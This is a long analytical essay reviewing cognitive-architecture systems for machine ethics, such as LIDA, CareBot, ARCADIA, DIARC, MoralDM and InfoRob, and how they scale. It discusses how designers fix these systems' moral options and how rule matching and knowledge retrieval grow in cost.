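Plebe gave his model no separate moral module, because brain areas involved in moral reasoning also handle emotions and other decisions. Researchers who built a model of moral behaviour in ICARUS suggest more broadly that morality is a special case of everyday cognition. On this view, a person uses the same mental processes to avoid cheating a friend as to avoid a traffic jam, and only the knowledge differs.

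Research discussed in Cushman (2015) similarly suggests that decisions about other people rely on much the same mechanisms as decisions about oneself. Cushman sees a difficulty, however, in that morality often feels like an absolute constraint, unlike ordinary personal concerns. An architecture can at least reproduce the behaviour without special machinery, as Soar does with its "prohibit" preference, which works the same way whether the reason is moral or practical. But this does not explain why people treat murder as absolutely prohibited but not most other unattractive actions.

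If the ICARUS researchers are right, moral programs may be narrow for the same reasons as other programs built on these architectures. In *Can We Understand Moral Thinking without Understanding Thinking?*, Greene (2018) makes the related argument that we must better understand how brains compose and manipulate structured thoughts before we can build morality into a machine that behaves flexibly. Progress on general reasoning would then matter more than another list of moral rules.

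The ICARUS model gives this view only limited support. A working program shows that general mechanisms are enough for the cases it handles, but not that people use only those mechanisms or that the same mechanisms could handle harder cases.

### Is a small task a fault?

Cognitive modellers have a good reason to write programs that do very little. An experimenter who wants to know whether personal force affects moral judgment tries to keep everything else the same. A model of that experiment should be equally bare, because extra objects and options would make it harder to tell which mechanism produced the result. The review *How Formal Models Can Illuminate Mechanisms of Moral Judgment and Decision Making* defends mathematical models on similar grounds, arguing that they can reveal hidden components of a decision by describing exactly how the features of a dilemma lead to it.

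These architectures are normally used for small tasks outside morality too. Kotseruba and Tsotsos list Clarion models of personality, coping with bullying at school, performing worse under pressure, and the effect of social anxiety on stereotyping, all checked against psychological data. Plebe even presents his scene with an apple as more realistic than earlier neural models of decision-making, one of which received only a signal for a gain or a loss.

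This defence justifies the short lists of options and the empty scenery, but it works less well for the hand-coded inputs. The volunteers had to understand the story, picture what would happen and decide which details mattered, and all of these are part of human moral judgment. A modeller who supplies the relevant features leaves these steps out of the model, even if its final ratings match the volunteers' perfectly.

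Modellers also lose much of the advantage of an architecture when they model each task in isolation. Allen Newell, one of Soar's creators, warned psychologists in 1973 that they would not understand the mind by settling one narrow question after another. He wanted theories that explained many different results with the same mechanisms. If modellers choose new features and settings for every task, a good fit on one task gives little support to the architecture as a whole.

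Modellers could answer Newell without building a large simulated world. They could use small tasks to test whether the Clarion program that rates trolley cases, with its drives and settings unchanged, also predicts how people judge lies, theft and broken promises. Success on all three would be much better evidence that the program explains moral judgment in general than an even closer fit to the trolley data would be.

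Matching human judgments would still not show that the program was ready for practical use. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and warn that carefully chosen scenarios may not test the reasoning that real use requires. This concern also applies to the trolley cases in Clarion and the medical cases in Moral Coppélia, where somebody selected the dilemmas and stated the options beforehand.

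The trolley and apple models were experiments on particular mechanisms, so their small size is poor evidence that cognitive architectures cannot support broader moral reasoning.

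## How do the systems built to act morally work, and who fixes their options?

A bare setting suits an experiment on human judgment, but people in a home, in a hospital or on a battlefield will put an agent in situations that its designers did not choose. Six of the nine systems that Hajdas reviewed are agents meant for such places. Their designers fixed the basic actions of all six in advance, although the plan for one, the LIDA care robot, was much more ambitious.

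### A moral argument inside LIDA

In 2010, Wallach, Franklin and Allen described in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making* how LIDA could work through a moral problem from start to finish. In their example, an employee has learned to use Photoshop at work and feels the urge to copy the expensive image-editing program onto a home computer.

LIDA makes most choices in a single cycle, and according to the model, people go through five to ten cycles per second. Feelings, each with a positive or negative value, strongly influence these quick choices. When LIDA links a feeling to an object or situation, that content becomes more likely to win the competition for broadcast, and some actions become more likely than others. An agent could therefore behave kindly without consulting any rule. It could also acquire prejudices, because it may come to attach negative feelings to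 anyone outside its own group. Wallach and colleagues wanted slower thinking, with explicit rules, to correct such habits.

This slower thinking usually begins when a situation seems new. It relies on codelets, which are small programs with one job each. Some propose actions, some object and some support, an idea that comes from the psychologist William James. The Photoshop case would go roughly as follows:

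1. A proposer wins the competition with the idea of copying the program, and LIDA broadcasts the idea.
2. The broadcast triggers a deliberation routine, which puts the proposal in working memory and starts a timer.
3. The proposal acts as a cue to long-term memory. Because the agent associates copying with stealing, it retrieves the rule against stealing.
4. An objector combines the rule with the proposal and wins a later broadcast: copying Photoshop would be stealing. The timer stops and resets.
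5. A supporter brings up the fact that most of the work at home would benefit the company. The timer starts again.
6. If the timer runs out before another objection arrives, the agent copies the program.

To keep a deliberation from going on forever, each codelet loses strength whenever its content wins, and the timer runs for less time after each restart. Wallach and colleagues also wanted a higher-level process that would detect when a deliberation had lasted too long and pick an option, but nobody had implemented it.

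The agent would also learn. If the rule against stealing came up often enough in similar cases, LIDA could form a narrower rule about unlicensed software and attach negative feelings to it. That rule would block the proposal before any argument began. After each action, another codelet would look for differences between the expected and actual results, and these differences would make the agent more or less likely to act that way again.

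This design has an advantage over a fixed list of options. When a strong objection outlasts a weak proposal, Wallach and colleagues expect the agent to be forced to come up with a more creative one. They say less about where creative proposals would come from. In their example, an architect who wants to fit a house among trees without cutting many down imagines different floor plans, using routines learned in training. An agent would need to learn comparable routines or get them from a programmer.

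It is also worrying that a strong urge can defeat a weak but correct objection, because the agent adopts whichever proposal remains when the timer runs out. Wallach and colleagues acknowledge that strongly activated proposals will in time prevail over weak objections, and that a deadline may force a decision before the agent has answered every objection. An objection may not come up if the agent has never associated the action with the relevant rule. For example, an agent that had not linked copying with stealing would copy Photoshop without hesitation. Whoever sets the initial strengths and associations therefore greatly influences the agent's morals.

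Wallach and colleagues describe LIDA itself as morally neutral. They also say the only way to know whether a complete version would have enough moral skill is to build and test one. At the time, only parts of LIDA were running.

### The care robot that Madl and Franklin built

The working program described five years after the 2010 plan was far simpler. *Constrained Incrementalist Moral Decision Making for a Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architecture* (Madl and Franklin, 2015) describes CareBot, a simulated robot that looks after elderly or disabled patients. Stan Franklin, whose team developed LIDA, had also worked on the 2010 plan.

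CareBot moves around a flat map that contains patients, a kitchen, a medicine cabinet, a toilet and a power socket. It can fetch food, drinks and medicine, alert a caregiver if a patient shows no vital signs, and recharge itself. In the main example, it has just reached one patient with food when another calls out. Two pieces of content compete for broadcast. One combines the nearby patient with the goal of delivering the food, and the other combines the call with the person who made it. Normally the first wins and CareBot hands over the food. If the call is a medical emergency, a detector gives the second piece much more activation, and CareBot attends to the caller.

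The moral rule here is that an emergency takes priority over a meal. Madl and Franklin built this rule into the detector and the strength of its signal, rather than writing it as a sentence that CareBot could retrieve and consider. This works as long as the detector recognises emergencies. If a patient with chest pain calls out politely, the detector might miss the emergency and the patient might have to wait until the other patient has eaten.

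This example does not require an argument between proposers and objectors, and CareBot could not have run one because LIDA did not yet have deliberate decision-making, although Franklin's earlier program for assigning sailors to jobs did. Madl and Franklin planned a "virtual window" in working memory where the agent could try out actions before taking them, but it was not developed enough to use. Some robots without a cognitive architecture simulate the consequences of their actions in a similar way.

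They show what this leaves out by changing the example so that the patient has diabetes and has asked for a very sugary dessert. A designer could add a detector for sugary food and link it to a feeling of concern, which would lead CareBot to call a human caregiver instead of handing over the dessert. But if no human answers, CareBot has to weigh the patient's right to choose against the danger to the patient's health. It would need deliberation, the virtual window and knowledge of how sugar affects people with diabetes. The extended example was a proposal, and CareBot could not do this weighing.

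They settled for so little partly because people do not agree on an ethical theory, and the available theories are often too vague to program. Another reason was that the problem becomes harder as the number of possible actions grows, so a robot that can do only a few things needs far less ethical knowledge. They therefore recommend limiting a robot's actions from the start. CareBot moves slowly and carries only light objects, and its designers chose its perceptions and actions to suit its few tasks.

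They also worried about computation. A utilitarian robot would have to simulate how each action would make everyone affected feel. To finish in time, it would have to limit how many people it considered and rely on quick emotional responses in difficult cases beyond that limit. Another method was to test general rules in the style of Immanuel Kant by simulating what happens when an agent applies them in different situations. They thought this was intractable with the processing power and cognitive models then available. They give no timings for either method, so their view does not show where the limit lies, but it is useful as the judgment of people who had tried to build such a system.

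About three million service robots were sold in 2012, and Madl and Franklin thought that robots able to harm people needed some safeguard even before anyone had solved ethics. They proposed starting with a few constraints and adding more as problems appeared.

For each new function, the designers would first write a set of moral tests. If a patient falls, for instance, acceptable results include calling for help and checking for injuries. Suppose a programmer later adds a rule that sends the robot to recharge when its battery is low. If the robot now leaves the fallen patient to recharge, the old test fails, and the programmer learns of the problem before the robot is used with patients. The same tests could also run while the robot is working and switch the robot off if one fails.

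Madl and Franklin suggest taking these tests from legal cases and from UNESCO's collections of bioethics case studies, but they report no results from such tests on CareBot. This probably explains why Hajdas and the Zürich survey disagree about how the system was evaluated.

The method is sensible engineering, and it would make a care robot safer in the situations the tests cover. It does not help in situations nobody thought to test, and it gives designers a reason to keep the list of actions short, since every new action can make the robot fail a test it used to pass.

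### Resisting the yellow key

Bello and Bridewell, who designed the ARCADIA agent, were interested in temptation. In *There Is No Agency Without Attention* (2017), they argue that an agent can behave intelligently without controlling its behaviour enough to be responsible for it. They give the example of Kenneth Parks, who, while sleepwalking, drove to his in-laws' house and killed his mother-in-law. A court acquitted him. He could drive a car and find a knife, but he could not consider what he was doing and stop himself.

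Bello and Bridewell compare three degrees of control. A thermostat responds to its surroundings in a fixed way. A thirsty deer that smells a bear can consider what might happen and change course. A person can also think about what they ought to do, decide whether to follow that norm, and stick to the decision when tempted. Bello and Bridewell put Soar agents on the deer's level. A Soar agent can simulate possible actions when it reaches an impasse, but in their view it is not aware of the norms that guide it, so it cannot reflect on them.

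An agent with a person's degree of control would have to recall a norm, apply it to the situation, check whether it is relevant and look for exceptions. Bello and Bridewell imagine a hungry man who has forgotten his wallet and sees a sandwich on a shop counter. Taking it would be stealing, because he has no permission. He could get permission by buying it, asking or negotiating, so he could offer to pay later. Thinking about the norm gives him this new option, while an agent with a fixed list of options could only steal the sandwich or go hungry.

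Commitment is the other half of Bello and Bridewell's theory. A person on a diet may move the doughnuts out of sight, and a writer may close a window to shut out street noise. Both know how their surroundings affect them and use that knowledge to stick to a decision. Bello and Bridewell think attention makes this possible, because it lets an agent consider its actions, goals and norms together and ignore distractions.

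*Self-control on the path toward artificial moral agency*, published in a 2025 journal volume, describes an agent built to show self-control, which has much less to consider. It has to keep its green key and resist the yellow one. To do this, the agent has to notice that it could pick up the yellow key, recognize that doing so would conflict with the norm, and stick to its commitment to the green key.

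The second of these steps is the hardest in ordinary life, and here the designers hard-coded it. People often give in to temptation because they fail to see that a rule applies, or persuade themselves that it does not. The ARCADIA agent cannot make either mistake with the yellow key, but only because the designers wrote a check for that key, and a different temptation would need another check. Moral rules also tend to have exceptions, and the agent's rule about the key has none. The agent would therefore do the wrong thing if it had a good reason to take the key, such as freeing someone trapped behind a locked door.

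The task is still a reasonable first demonstration of self-control, because two keys are enough to separate the ability to stick to a decision from the ability to make a good one. The 2017 theory also requires an agent that can look for exceptions and deliberately break a norm when another matters more, and bringing back the green key is no evidence of either ability.

### Asimov's laws in the kitchen

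The Soar home robot that Van Dang and colleagues described in 2017 scores its three possible replies to a request for food using the laws of robotics from Isaac Asimov's science fiction. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human or allow one to come to harm through inaction. The second requires it to obey human orders unless they conflict with the first. The third requires it to protect itself unless that conflicts with the first two.

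An example with invented numbers shows how laws can become scores. A person with diabetes asks for cake. The designer gives each option one number for its effect on health and another for obedience, and the robot adds them:

| Option | Health | Obedience | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serve the cake | −10 | +3 | −7 |
| Offer fruit | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Refuse | 0 | −3 | −3 |

The robot offers fruit. Suppose the person asks instead for a plain biscuit, which is only slightly unhealthy and scores −1 for health. Serving it totals +2, so the robot brings the biscuit. This breaks Asimov's first law, which puts avoiding any harm ahead of obeying any order, although the choice seems reasonable. To keep the laws in strict order, the designer would have to make even the smallest harm count for more than full obedience, and the robot would then refuse the biscuit as well. A designer has to choose between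 scores and strict laws because they are different moral rules. Hajdas describes the Soar robot both as an agent that obeys constraints and as one that makes utilitarian decisions.

Asimov's laws also leave out respect for autonomy, which matters in a home. Under them, a person's wishes count only as orders, and any threat to health overrides those wishes, even when an adult understands the risks of a slice of birthday cake and wants it anyway. Trappl, who edited the book that contains the CareBot chapter, considers medical ethics the obvious system for a robot that helps people at home. Its principles are the three duties that Moral Coppélia uses, which include respect for autonomy, and a fourth, fairness.

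The robot can also fail when its scoring is sound but its health data is wrong or incomplete. An old diagnosis or an unrecorded allergy could lead it to refuse safe food or serve something dangerous.

### Two opinions about a drone strike

In 2019, Yilmaz and Sivaraj built duty-based and utility-based agents in an architecture called Cogent. Both kinds of agent face the same simulated drone mission, so any difference between their decisions comes from the moral theory. A simple display lets researchers follow the agents' reasoning.

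The designers supplied the duties, utilities and options, and they also had to decide which facts about the mission the agents would consider. Trappl begins his book with a story from 1906 that illustrates the difficulty. An inventor offers a ruler a piano with crimes written on the black keys and excuses on the white ones. Pressing the right keys produces a verdict at once, but the verdict cannot reflect an excuse that has no key.

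A Cogent agent has a similar weakness. If the mission data wrongly identify civilians as fighters, both agents may follow their principles correctly and still kill the wrong people. An unsure human commander could wait for better pictures or ask for another source, but an agent that can only approve or reject a strike would have to treat its doubt as a reason for one or the other. The display would help an investigator find out afterwards why the agent made its decision, but not whether duties or utilities were the better guide.

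### The robot that will not plan a photograph

DIARC gives its robots a more general way of refusing. Scheutz and Malle, in *Think and Do the Right Thing* (2014), describe their first changes to the part of the architecture that carries out action scripts, which are sequences of actions leading to a goal. Each script can come with a list of impermissible actions, like Scheutz's ImpAct, that depends on the situation. If the next action is on the list, the program proceeds as follows:

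1. It looks for another action that would serve the same purpose, and may ask the planner for a completely new plan.
2. If it finds none, it consults a moral reasoner, provided that the robot has one, to find out whether leaving the action undone would be worse than doing it.
3. If the reasoner recommends an exception, the robot performs the action. Otherwise the script fails.

The search for alternatives matters because the planner can combine the robot's basic actions in ways nobody wrote out beforehand. The designer still supplies the basic actions and the prohibited ones. The difficult moral question of whether to make an exception goes to a separate reasoner, and the description of these first changes does not explain how that reasoner would decide.

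Scheutz and Malle also let designers prohibit states of the world. It is easier to prohibit the state of a patient being dehydrated than to list every action that could lead to it. But the robot then has to work out whether a goal implies a prohibited state, and without some limit its reasoning might never finish. Scheutz and Malle did not know how best to set that limit.

They use the care robot that cannot reach its supervisor to show what explicit moral reasoning might add. The robot ought to relieve the patient's pain, and it ought not to give medication without permission. In deontic logic, a notation for obligation and permission in which O means "it is obligatory that", its position is:

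O(give medication) and O(not give medication)

With the connection down, the robot cannot both give the medication and follow the rule that it must first get permission. One way out uses Kant's principle that a person can only have a duty to do what is possible. The robot cannot get permission, so it has no duty to get it. It can drop the rule, give the medication and record its reasoning for the supervisor.

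The conclusion seems right here because the robot has information that the medication is harmless, but the argument does not depend on that fact. A robot could use the same steps to justify giving a dangerous drug whenever the connection failed, even though being unable to reach a supervisor would then be a good reason to wait. The formula does not include the purpose of the permission rule, which the robot would need to distinguish the two cases.

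Jackson and colleagues gave their robot one prohibition that depends on the situation, a rule against taking pictures in washrooms. The robot may take pictures in other rooms, so it makes a finer distinction than one with a general ban on photography.

The rule works only if the robot knows which room is which. If its map mislabels a washroom, the robot could take pictures there. The rule is also narrow. It does not stop the robot from announcing who is in the washroom, which many people would object to just as strongly. People usually understand that both actions are wrong for the same reason, but the robot has only the rule about photographs.

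### A conversation about masks

The ACT-R robot, which Augello and colleagues call InfoRob, had the most contact with people outside the laboratory. It appeared to users as an animated figure on a screen. Its behaviour depends on a set of needs. It starts with a social need to greet the user and introduce itself, then needs to find out what the user knows about COVID-19 and whether the user intends to follow the rules. If the user is unwilling, a need to persuade arises. Later the robot needs to bring its story to a crisis, which is the purpose of the imagined mask allergy.

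The robot chooses its type of remark according to the user's need. If the user knows little, it gives information. If the user refuses to wear a mask, it picks at random from three types of argument: appealing to the majority, appealing to someone's authority, or framing the choice as a loss. In one loss argument, the robot warns that going without a mask raises the risk of infection by 80 per cent and endangers family and friends.

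ACT-R decides which stored knowledge to retrieve by giving each item an activation:

activation = past use + Σ (weight of each item in the current goal × strength of its association) + noise

Past use is higher for items the program has used recently or often. The noise is a small random amount. The noise and the random choice of argument allow conversations to vary even when users say similar things. This makes the robot less predictable, but it can still make only its prewritten remarks.

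The robot's moral rule is an extra need for open-mindedness, which prompts it to suggest distancing and handwashing. Without this need, the robot raises the allergy problem but offers no alternative.

Sixty-three native Italian speakers took part, 40 women and 23 men. The researchers looked especially for people who had expressed negative opinions about vaccines, but found few willing to join. Only four participants disagreed with wearing a mask and seven with getting vaccinated. Since the robot used its persuasive arguments only on people who disagreed, the results for three techniques come from very few users.

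Within this group, people who heard the arguments from authority and from loss agreed with them more than those who did not. The appeal to the majority had the opposite effect. Augello and colleagues accept that the numbers are too small for definite conclusions. The sceptics rated the effectiveness of the conversation at around 5 out of 10, while participants as a whole gave the interaction an average of 8.79.

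The randomised comparison of the open-minded robot with the other version is better evidence. Users of the open-minded robot gave higher scores for re-evaluating their opinions, and Augello and colleagues conclude from this that the story is persuasive only when the robot follows the principles of virtue ethics.

A simpler explanation is that the other robot described a problem and left it unsolved, so users may have disliked the unfinished conversation, whatever they thought of the robot's character. A fairer comparison would have given that robot a reply of similar length that ignored the allergy. It is also unclear what participants were re-evaluating, since nearly all of them already accepted masks. They were not asked which way their views had moved.

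InfoRob would fail to help a user whose difficulty was not in the script. For example, a deaf person who relies on lip-reading has a good reason to want other people's masks off, and advice about handwashing does not address it. An open-minded person would ask what might help, but InfoRob's open-mindedness is limited to one kind of scripted concession.

### Did a body or live users widen the choice?

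Neither study did much to widen its system's options. Jackson and colleagues made the environment more realistic by using recordings from a real robot's sensors, but the planner still had the same few actions. InfoRob's users could respond in ways its designers did not control, so the study really tested how people react, but the robot could still use only prepared remarks.

Augello and colleagues hope to move InfoRob into a physical robot, which could see whether a person is wearing a mask without asking. That would give it better information about when to start persuading, but it would not add any new ways to respond. The participants were not convinced that a real robot would help much more, and rated the idea 6.57 out of 10 on average, with wide disagreement.

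Designers can have a reason to remove options from a physical robot because, unlike a simulated one, it can hurt people, and they have to answer for every movement they allow. Madl and Franklin point to a personal robot whose builders limited its force, speed and range of movement so that it could not injure anyone. They also suggest preventing a care robot from swinging its arm fully, because a small movement is enough for its work.

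## Are cognitive architectures themselves too hard to scale?

Hajdas partly blames the narrowness of the moral systems on the difficulty of scaling cognitive architectures. Four tasks can take more work as a system's knowledge, surroundings and range of choices grow. The program has to match its rules against working memory and find the right items in long-term memory, and better algorithms can reduce the work in both tasks. But people do most of the work in the other two, which are writing the knowledge and connecting the program to sensors and ordinary language.

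### Matching rules against working memory

On every cycle, an architecture such as Soar checks which rules apply and, because most rules contain variables, which objects they apply to. Suppose a care robot has the fairness rule *if resident A has waited longer than resident B, help A first*. With 100 residents, there are 100 × 99 = 9,900 ways to fill in A and B, and 970,200 ways to fill in a rule that compares three residents.

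Doorenbos (1995), in *Production Matching for Large Learning Systems*, gives a formula for the worst case. If working memory holds W facts, and every fact satisfies each of a rule's C conditions, then:

number of matches = W^C

| Conditions in the rule | Matches with 10 facts | Matches with 20 facts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 20 |
| 2 | 100 | 400 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 8,000 |
| 5 | 100,000 | 3,200,000 |

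Doubling the number of facts doubles the matches for a rule with one condition and multiplies them by 32 for a rule with five. Designers can prevent this growth by allowing each object only one value for each attribute. Matching time for a rule then rises only in proportion to the number of facts and conditions. But a resident could have only one entry under "friend", and the designer might need many more rules to express the same knowledge.

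Most programs stay far from the worst case because most facts don't match most conditions. Soar also avoids repeating work by using Rete, a method Forgy published in 1982. A hospital robot might have the rule *if a patient is in pain, and a nurse is in the same room, tell the nurse*. Rete keeps lists of the patients in pain, the room each patient is in and the room each nurse is in. It also stores partial matches, such as "Mr Ali is in pain and in room 4".

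If two of the 20 patients are in pain and five nurses are on duty, testing every combination of items on the three lists would take 2 × 20 × 5 = 200 checks. When a nurse walks into another room, Rete only has to compare the new room with the two stored partial matches. Rules that begin with the same conditions share lists.

### What happens with 100,000 rules

When Forgy described Rete, it was in use for systems of a few hundred to just over a thousand patterns. Programs that learn, as Soar does from its impasses, can acquire far more. In several systems of the late 1980s and early 1990s, matching the learned rules took more time than the rules saved, which researchers call the utility problem.

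*Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* separates two causes. A single rule may take a great deal of computation to match, like the five-condition rule in the table, or a great many rules that each take little computation may add up.

Doorenbos studied what happens when a program accumulates many rules that are each quick to match. He had seven Soar programs, written by people with different research interests, learn at least 100,000 rules each. In all seven, matching time with ordinary Rete rose in direct proportion to the number of rules. Most of the extra work was useless, because each change to working memory led Rete to check an average of about 6,300 empty lists and only 14 that contained anything to compare.

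His improved version, Rete/UL, disconnects a comparison while one of its lists is empty and reconnects it when an item arrives. With 100,000 rules, this made matching 44 to 225 times faster, depending on the program. Each change to working memory took roughly a tenth of a millisecond or less on the computers of the time. An agent could make several hundred such changes within the 50 milliseconds that Laird allows for one human-like decision cycle.

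The improvement also determined whether learning was worthwhile. In a program that planned the assembly of printed circuit boards, learning doubled the time needed for a set of test problems with ordinary Rete, from 805 to 1,641 seconds, but cut it from 756 to 175 seconds with Rete/UL. Learning also made three other programs faster. The remaining three, which learned to classify things more accurately, became slower, and one took nearly five times as long as it did without learning.

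*Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* describes a production system with 113,938 learned rules, more than any other had at the time. *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules* refers to later work with over a million.

A large number of rules does not make a program broad, however. The circuit-board program had 100,000 rules and could only assemble circuit boards. Doorenbos also increased only the number of rules, not the number of facts in working memory. Working memory typically holds tens or hundreds of facts, he writes, and an agent that kept track of everyone in a hospital might need many more.

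Moral rules could be harder to match than most rules. Doorenbos proves that matching time need not depend on the number of rules if their conditions test only whether certain facts are present and whether values are equal, though the method in his proof would be far too slow to use in practice. The proof does not cover conditions with "not" in them or comparisons such as "less than", because a single situation can then satisfy nearly every rule. Moral rules often need both. For example, a carer must not read a resident's letters if the resident has *not* agreed, and the fairness rule depends on who has waited *longer*.

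A program with 100,000 moral exceptions might therefore slow down badly. No system in Hajdas's review was anywhere near that size.

### MoralDM and its million facts

Architectures store most of their knowledge in long-term memory, where it does not add to the work of matching. But the program then has to search that memory, and as the memory grows, the search can take longer and can return something that looks relevant but isn't.

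MoralDM, a program from Northwestern University, had a very large memory for a moral reasoning system. Dehghani, Tomai and colleagues gave it 1.2 million facts about everyday objects, people and events, drawn from ResearchCyc, a general knowledge base built by the company Cycorp (*An Integrated Reasoning Approach to Moral Decision-Making*, 2008). MoralDM runs on its own reasoning engine instead of Soar or ACT-R, but it has the same problem finding relevant facts in a large store of symbols.

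The program tries to match most people's answers to dilemmas from psychology experiments. In one, a convoy is taking food to a refugee camp during a famine. Sending it to a second camp would save 1,000 people there, but 100 people in the first camp would die. Participants tended not to redirect the convoy.

MoralDM has two modes. In utilitarian mode, it picks the option with the best total outcome. It switches to deontological mode if the dilemma involves a sacred value, which is something, such as a human life, that people refuse to trade for other benefits. In this mode, it gives less weight to numbers and favors inaction over action.

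A number called k, between 0 and 1, controls how much the outcomes matter. Two outcomes with values A and B count as close if:

|A − B| ≤ k × (the larger of |A| and |B|)

Suppose one option is worth 1,000 and another 600. If k is 0.2, they must differ by 200 or less to count as close, so MoralDM treats them as different. If k is 0.5, the limit is 500 and they count as close. A sacred value raises k. If the outcomes then count as close, MoralDM chooses the option that does not violate the sacred value. Otherwise, it chooses the better outcome, even if that violates the sacred value.

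In the convoy dilemma, redirecting the trucks scores 900 and doing nothing scores −900. Dehghani and colleagues report that k rises to 1, so the options count as close and the program leaves the convoy alone. The formula printed in their paper does not give this result, because the scores differ by 1,800 and even the highest value of k allows a difference of only 900. The program may have used a slightly different formula.

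Alongside these rules, MoralDM reasons by analogy. It compares the pattern of causes and effects in the new dilemma with the pattern in every dilemma it has already solved. The convoy resembles a dilemma about road safety, in which moving money to another area would save 200 lives there but lead to 50 deaths in the first area. MoralDM's answer to that dilemma was not to move the money, so the analogy supports not moving the convoy. When several solved dilemmas are similar enough, the program uses the majority answer. If the analogy and the rules give different answers, it uses the one from the rules.

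MoralDM gave the same answer as most participants on all eight dilemmas in one test and on 11 of the 12 in another. In the second test, its rules alone produced eight of the 11 matching answers, and analogy produced the other three.

### A cheaper way to find a similar case

Comparing a new dilemma with every stored one is easy when there are only eight, but Blass and Forbus (2015) argue in *Moral Decision-Making by Analogy* that it would be computationally intractable with as many memories as a person has. "Too slow" would be more accurate, because the number of comparisons grows only in proportion to the number of stored cases. Blass and Forbus did not measure how slow it would be.

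They replaced it with a two-stage search called MAC/FAC. The first stage reduces each case to a list of numbers describing its contents and quickly compares these lists. The second stage runs the full comparison on at most three of the best candidates. Because the first stage still covers every case, the work grows with memory, but each extra case adds very little.

The quick stage can mislead the program because it favours superficial similarity. In one pair of dilemmas, a bomb is about to kill nine people in a restaurant. In the first version, somebody could throw the bomb onto the patio, where it would kill one guest. In the second, somebody could throw a guest onto the bomb. Most people accept throwing the bomb but not the guest. The two stories are each other's closest match in their details, so a program that remembers one is likely to retrieve it as a guide to the other, even though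 the right answers are opposite.

Blass and Forbus therefore let the program merge similar solved cases into a generalisation. The program records how often each fact appears in the merged cases and ignores the rare ones when making comparisons. Details such as bombs and trolleys drop out, leaving the pattern the cases share, for example that one person's death is the means of saving the others.

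They compared four methods:

- a MAC/FAC search of generalisations only
- a MAC/FAC search of generalisations and individual cases together
- a MAC/FAC search of individual cases only
- the full comparison with every individual case.

The test used eight dilemmas in four easily confused pairs. For each dilemma, the program tried every possible selection of the other seven as its stock of solved cases. Searching generalisations alone was exactly as accurate as the full comparison. The three MAC/FAC searches did about equally well with up to four solved cases, but with five to seven, searching generalisations alone did better than the other two. The program had to search again 35 per cent of the time when it used only individual cases, and 25 per cent when it used generalisations, with or without the individual cases.

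This is good evidence that a program can find the right moral precedent with a search that takes less computation. But the full comparison never involved more than seven cases, so the result is not evidence about large memories. The task was also easier than it sounds, because rules had already worked out how many people each option affected and whether it used a death as a means, and each solved case came with a justification in those terms. A consistency check then rejected any analogy whose implications contradicted facts the program already had. As a result, the program could fail to answer but could not give a wrong answer.

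Blass and Forbus say they used only these eight dilemmas partly because the right answer to all their others was to do nothing. A program could do well on those by always recommending inaction. If the other dilemmas include the 12 from 2008, as seems likely, MoralDM's score of 11 is much less impressive.

MoralDM had over a million facts but only a few solved dilemmas, so it was short of moral examples long before retrieval could have become too slow.

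### Writing the knowledge

MoralDM had gaps in its knowledge despite the size of its memory. One of the 12 dilemmas in 2008 was about Israeli settlements, and the rules gave no answer because the program lacked the information that land could be a sacred value for Israelis. A general knowledge base can contain many facts about land without including who would refuse to give it up. Somebody has to add that knowledge for each community and each value.

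Doorenbos describes writing large amounts of knowledge by hand as slow, tedious and error-prone, which is why researchers wanted programs to learn. But the learning in his circuit-board program was meant to speed up familiar work, and it didn't enable the program to do new kinds of work. This kind of learning would help a care robot make its usual decisions faster, but it wouldn't teach the robot that reading someone's letters is wrong. A moral program could learn from examples, as the classification programs did, but people would have to collect and label the examples.

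TacAir-Soar, a Soar program that flew simulated military aircraft, shows how far hand-written knowledge can go. *Automated Intelligent Pilots for Combat Flight Simulation* (Jones, Laird and colleagues, 1999) reports that the program could carry out most of the missions that the US military flies in fixed-wing aircraft. In a continuous 48-hour exercise in 1997, it flew every American fixed-wing aircraft in the simulation.

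TacAir-Soar also worked with people. *Participation of TacAir-Soar in RoadRunner and Coyote Exercises*, by Nielsen, Smoot and Dennison, describes five days of training in July 1998, when the system flew more than 200 sorties alongside human pilots in flight simulators. During the first two days, its aircraft shot down more enemies than the trainees did. One pilot who had lost sight of the flight leader mistakenly joined up with a computer-flown aircraft and followed it for some distance.

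Both accounts come from people involved with the system, and Nielsen's company was set up to bring it into military use, so they had reason to describe it favourably. But the program ran for days in exercises organised by other people, with far more going on than in the simulated worlds of any of the moral systems.

The simulated pilots had advantages that most moral projects lack. Work on TacAir-Soar began in 1992, and two universities developed it with money from DARPA, the US military's research agency. The developers also had sources for the program's rules, because human pilots have written doctrine and years of training in standard procedures. They linked the rules to the doctrine and expert interviews behind them, so when an aircraft did something odd, an expert could look up the reason for the rule and say whether it was correct. Nielsen and colleagues judged the program by how well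 it flew, fought and followed orders, and did not require it to decide whether an attack was justified.

A small team also has to learn the architecture before it can write anything, which Hajdas considers a serious obstacle. Learning it is harder because architectures often change over the years without good documentation, according to Kotseruba and Tsotsos, although Soar and Clarion are better documented than most. They add that publications often don't make clear which of an agent's abilities come with the architecture, so a newcomer may choose one because of an impressive robot and then discover that the architecture doesn't include the abilities that made the robot impressive.

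The learning curve cannot be the whole explanation, because many people have learned to use these architectures. Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 practical projects that used the architectures they reviewed. But a team that spends most of a short grant learning Soar has little time left to encode moral knowledge.

### Connecting rules to the world

Production rules match symbols, so a system must first convert camera images and human speech into symbols. Kotseruba and Tsotsos note that symbolic architectures are good at planning and reasoning but less able to handle perception and changing surroundings. At the time of their review, Soar had no real perceptual system for physical sensors, so the designers of Rosie, a Soar robot, had to build their own.

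Moral rules use symbols that are especially hard to apply to what a robot senses. Recognising a cup in a camera image is already hard, and a care robot may also need to recognise whether someone is confused, is joking or has agreed to a particular action.

Language caused trouble even in MoralDM, which had no cameras. Dehghani and colleagues rewrote the dilemmas in simplified English and used another program to help translate them into logic, partly because a researcher who writes the logic by hand can, without meaning to, choose a version that leads to the desired answer. But the program could not translate eight of the 12 dilemmas in the larger test, so the researchers had to write those by hand. Blass and Forbus also had to correct translations, for instance by adding that when a trolley hits a bus, the passengers die.

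TacAir-Soar avoided much of this problem. The aircraft and their surroundings were simulated, so nobody had to connect the rules to real cameras or radar. Pilots already use short standard phrases on the radio, and after five minutes of practice with the program's vocabulary, a new pilot could lead its aircraft into combat. But one pilot departed from that vocabulary, with wording so imprecise that the computer-flown wingman drifted out of sight. When the pilot then told it to turn to a heading of 270, it asked for an authentication code and kept flying in the same direction, because its procedures required it to verify unknown instructions.

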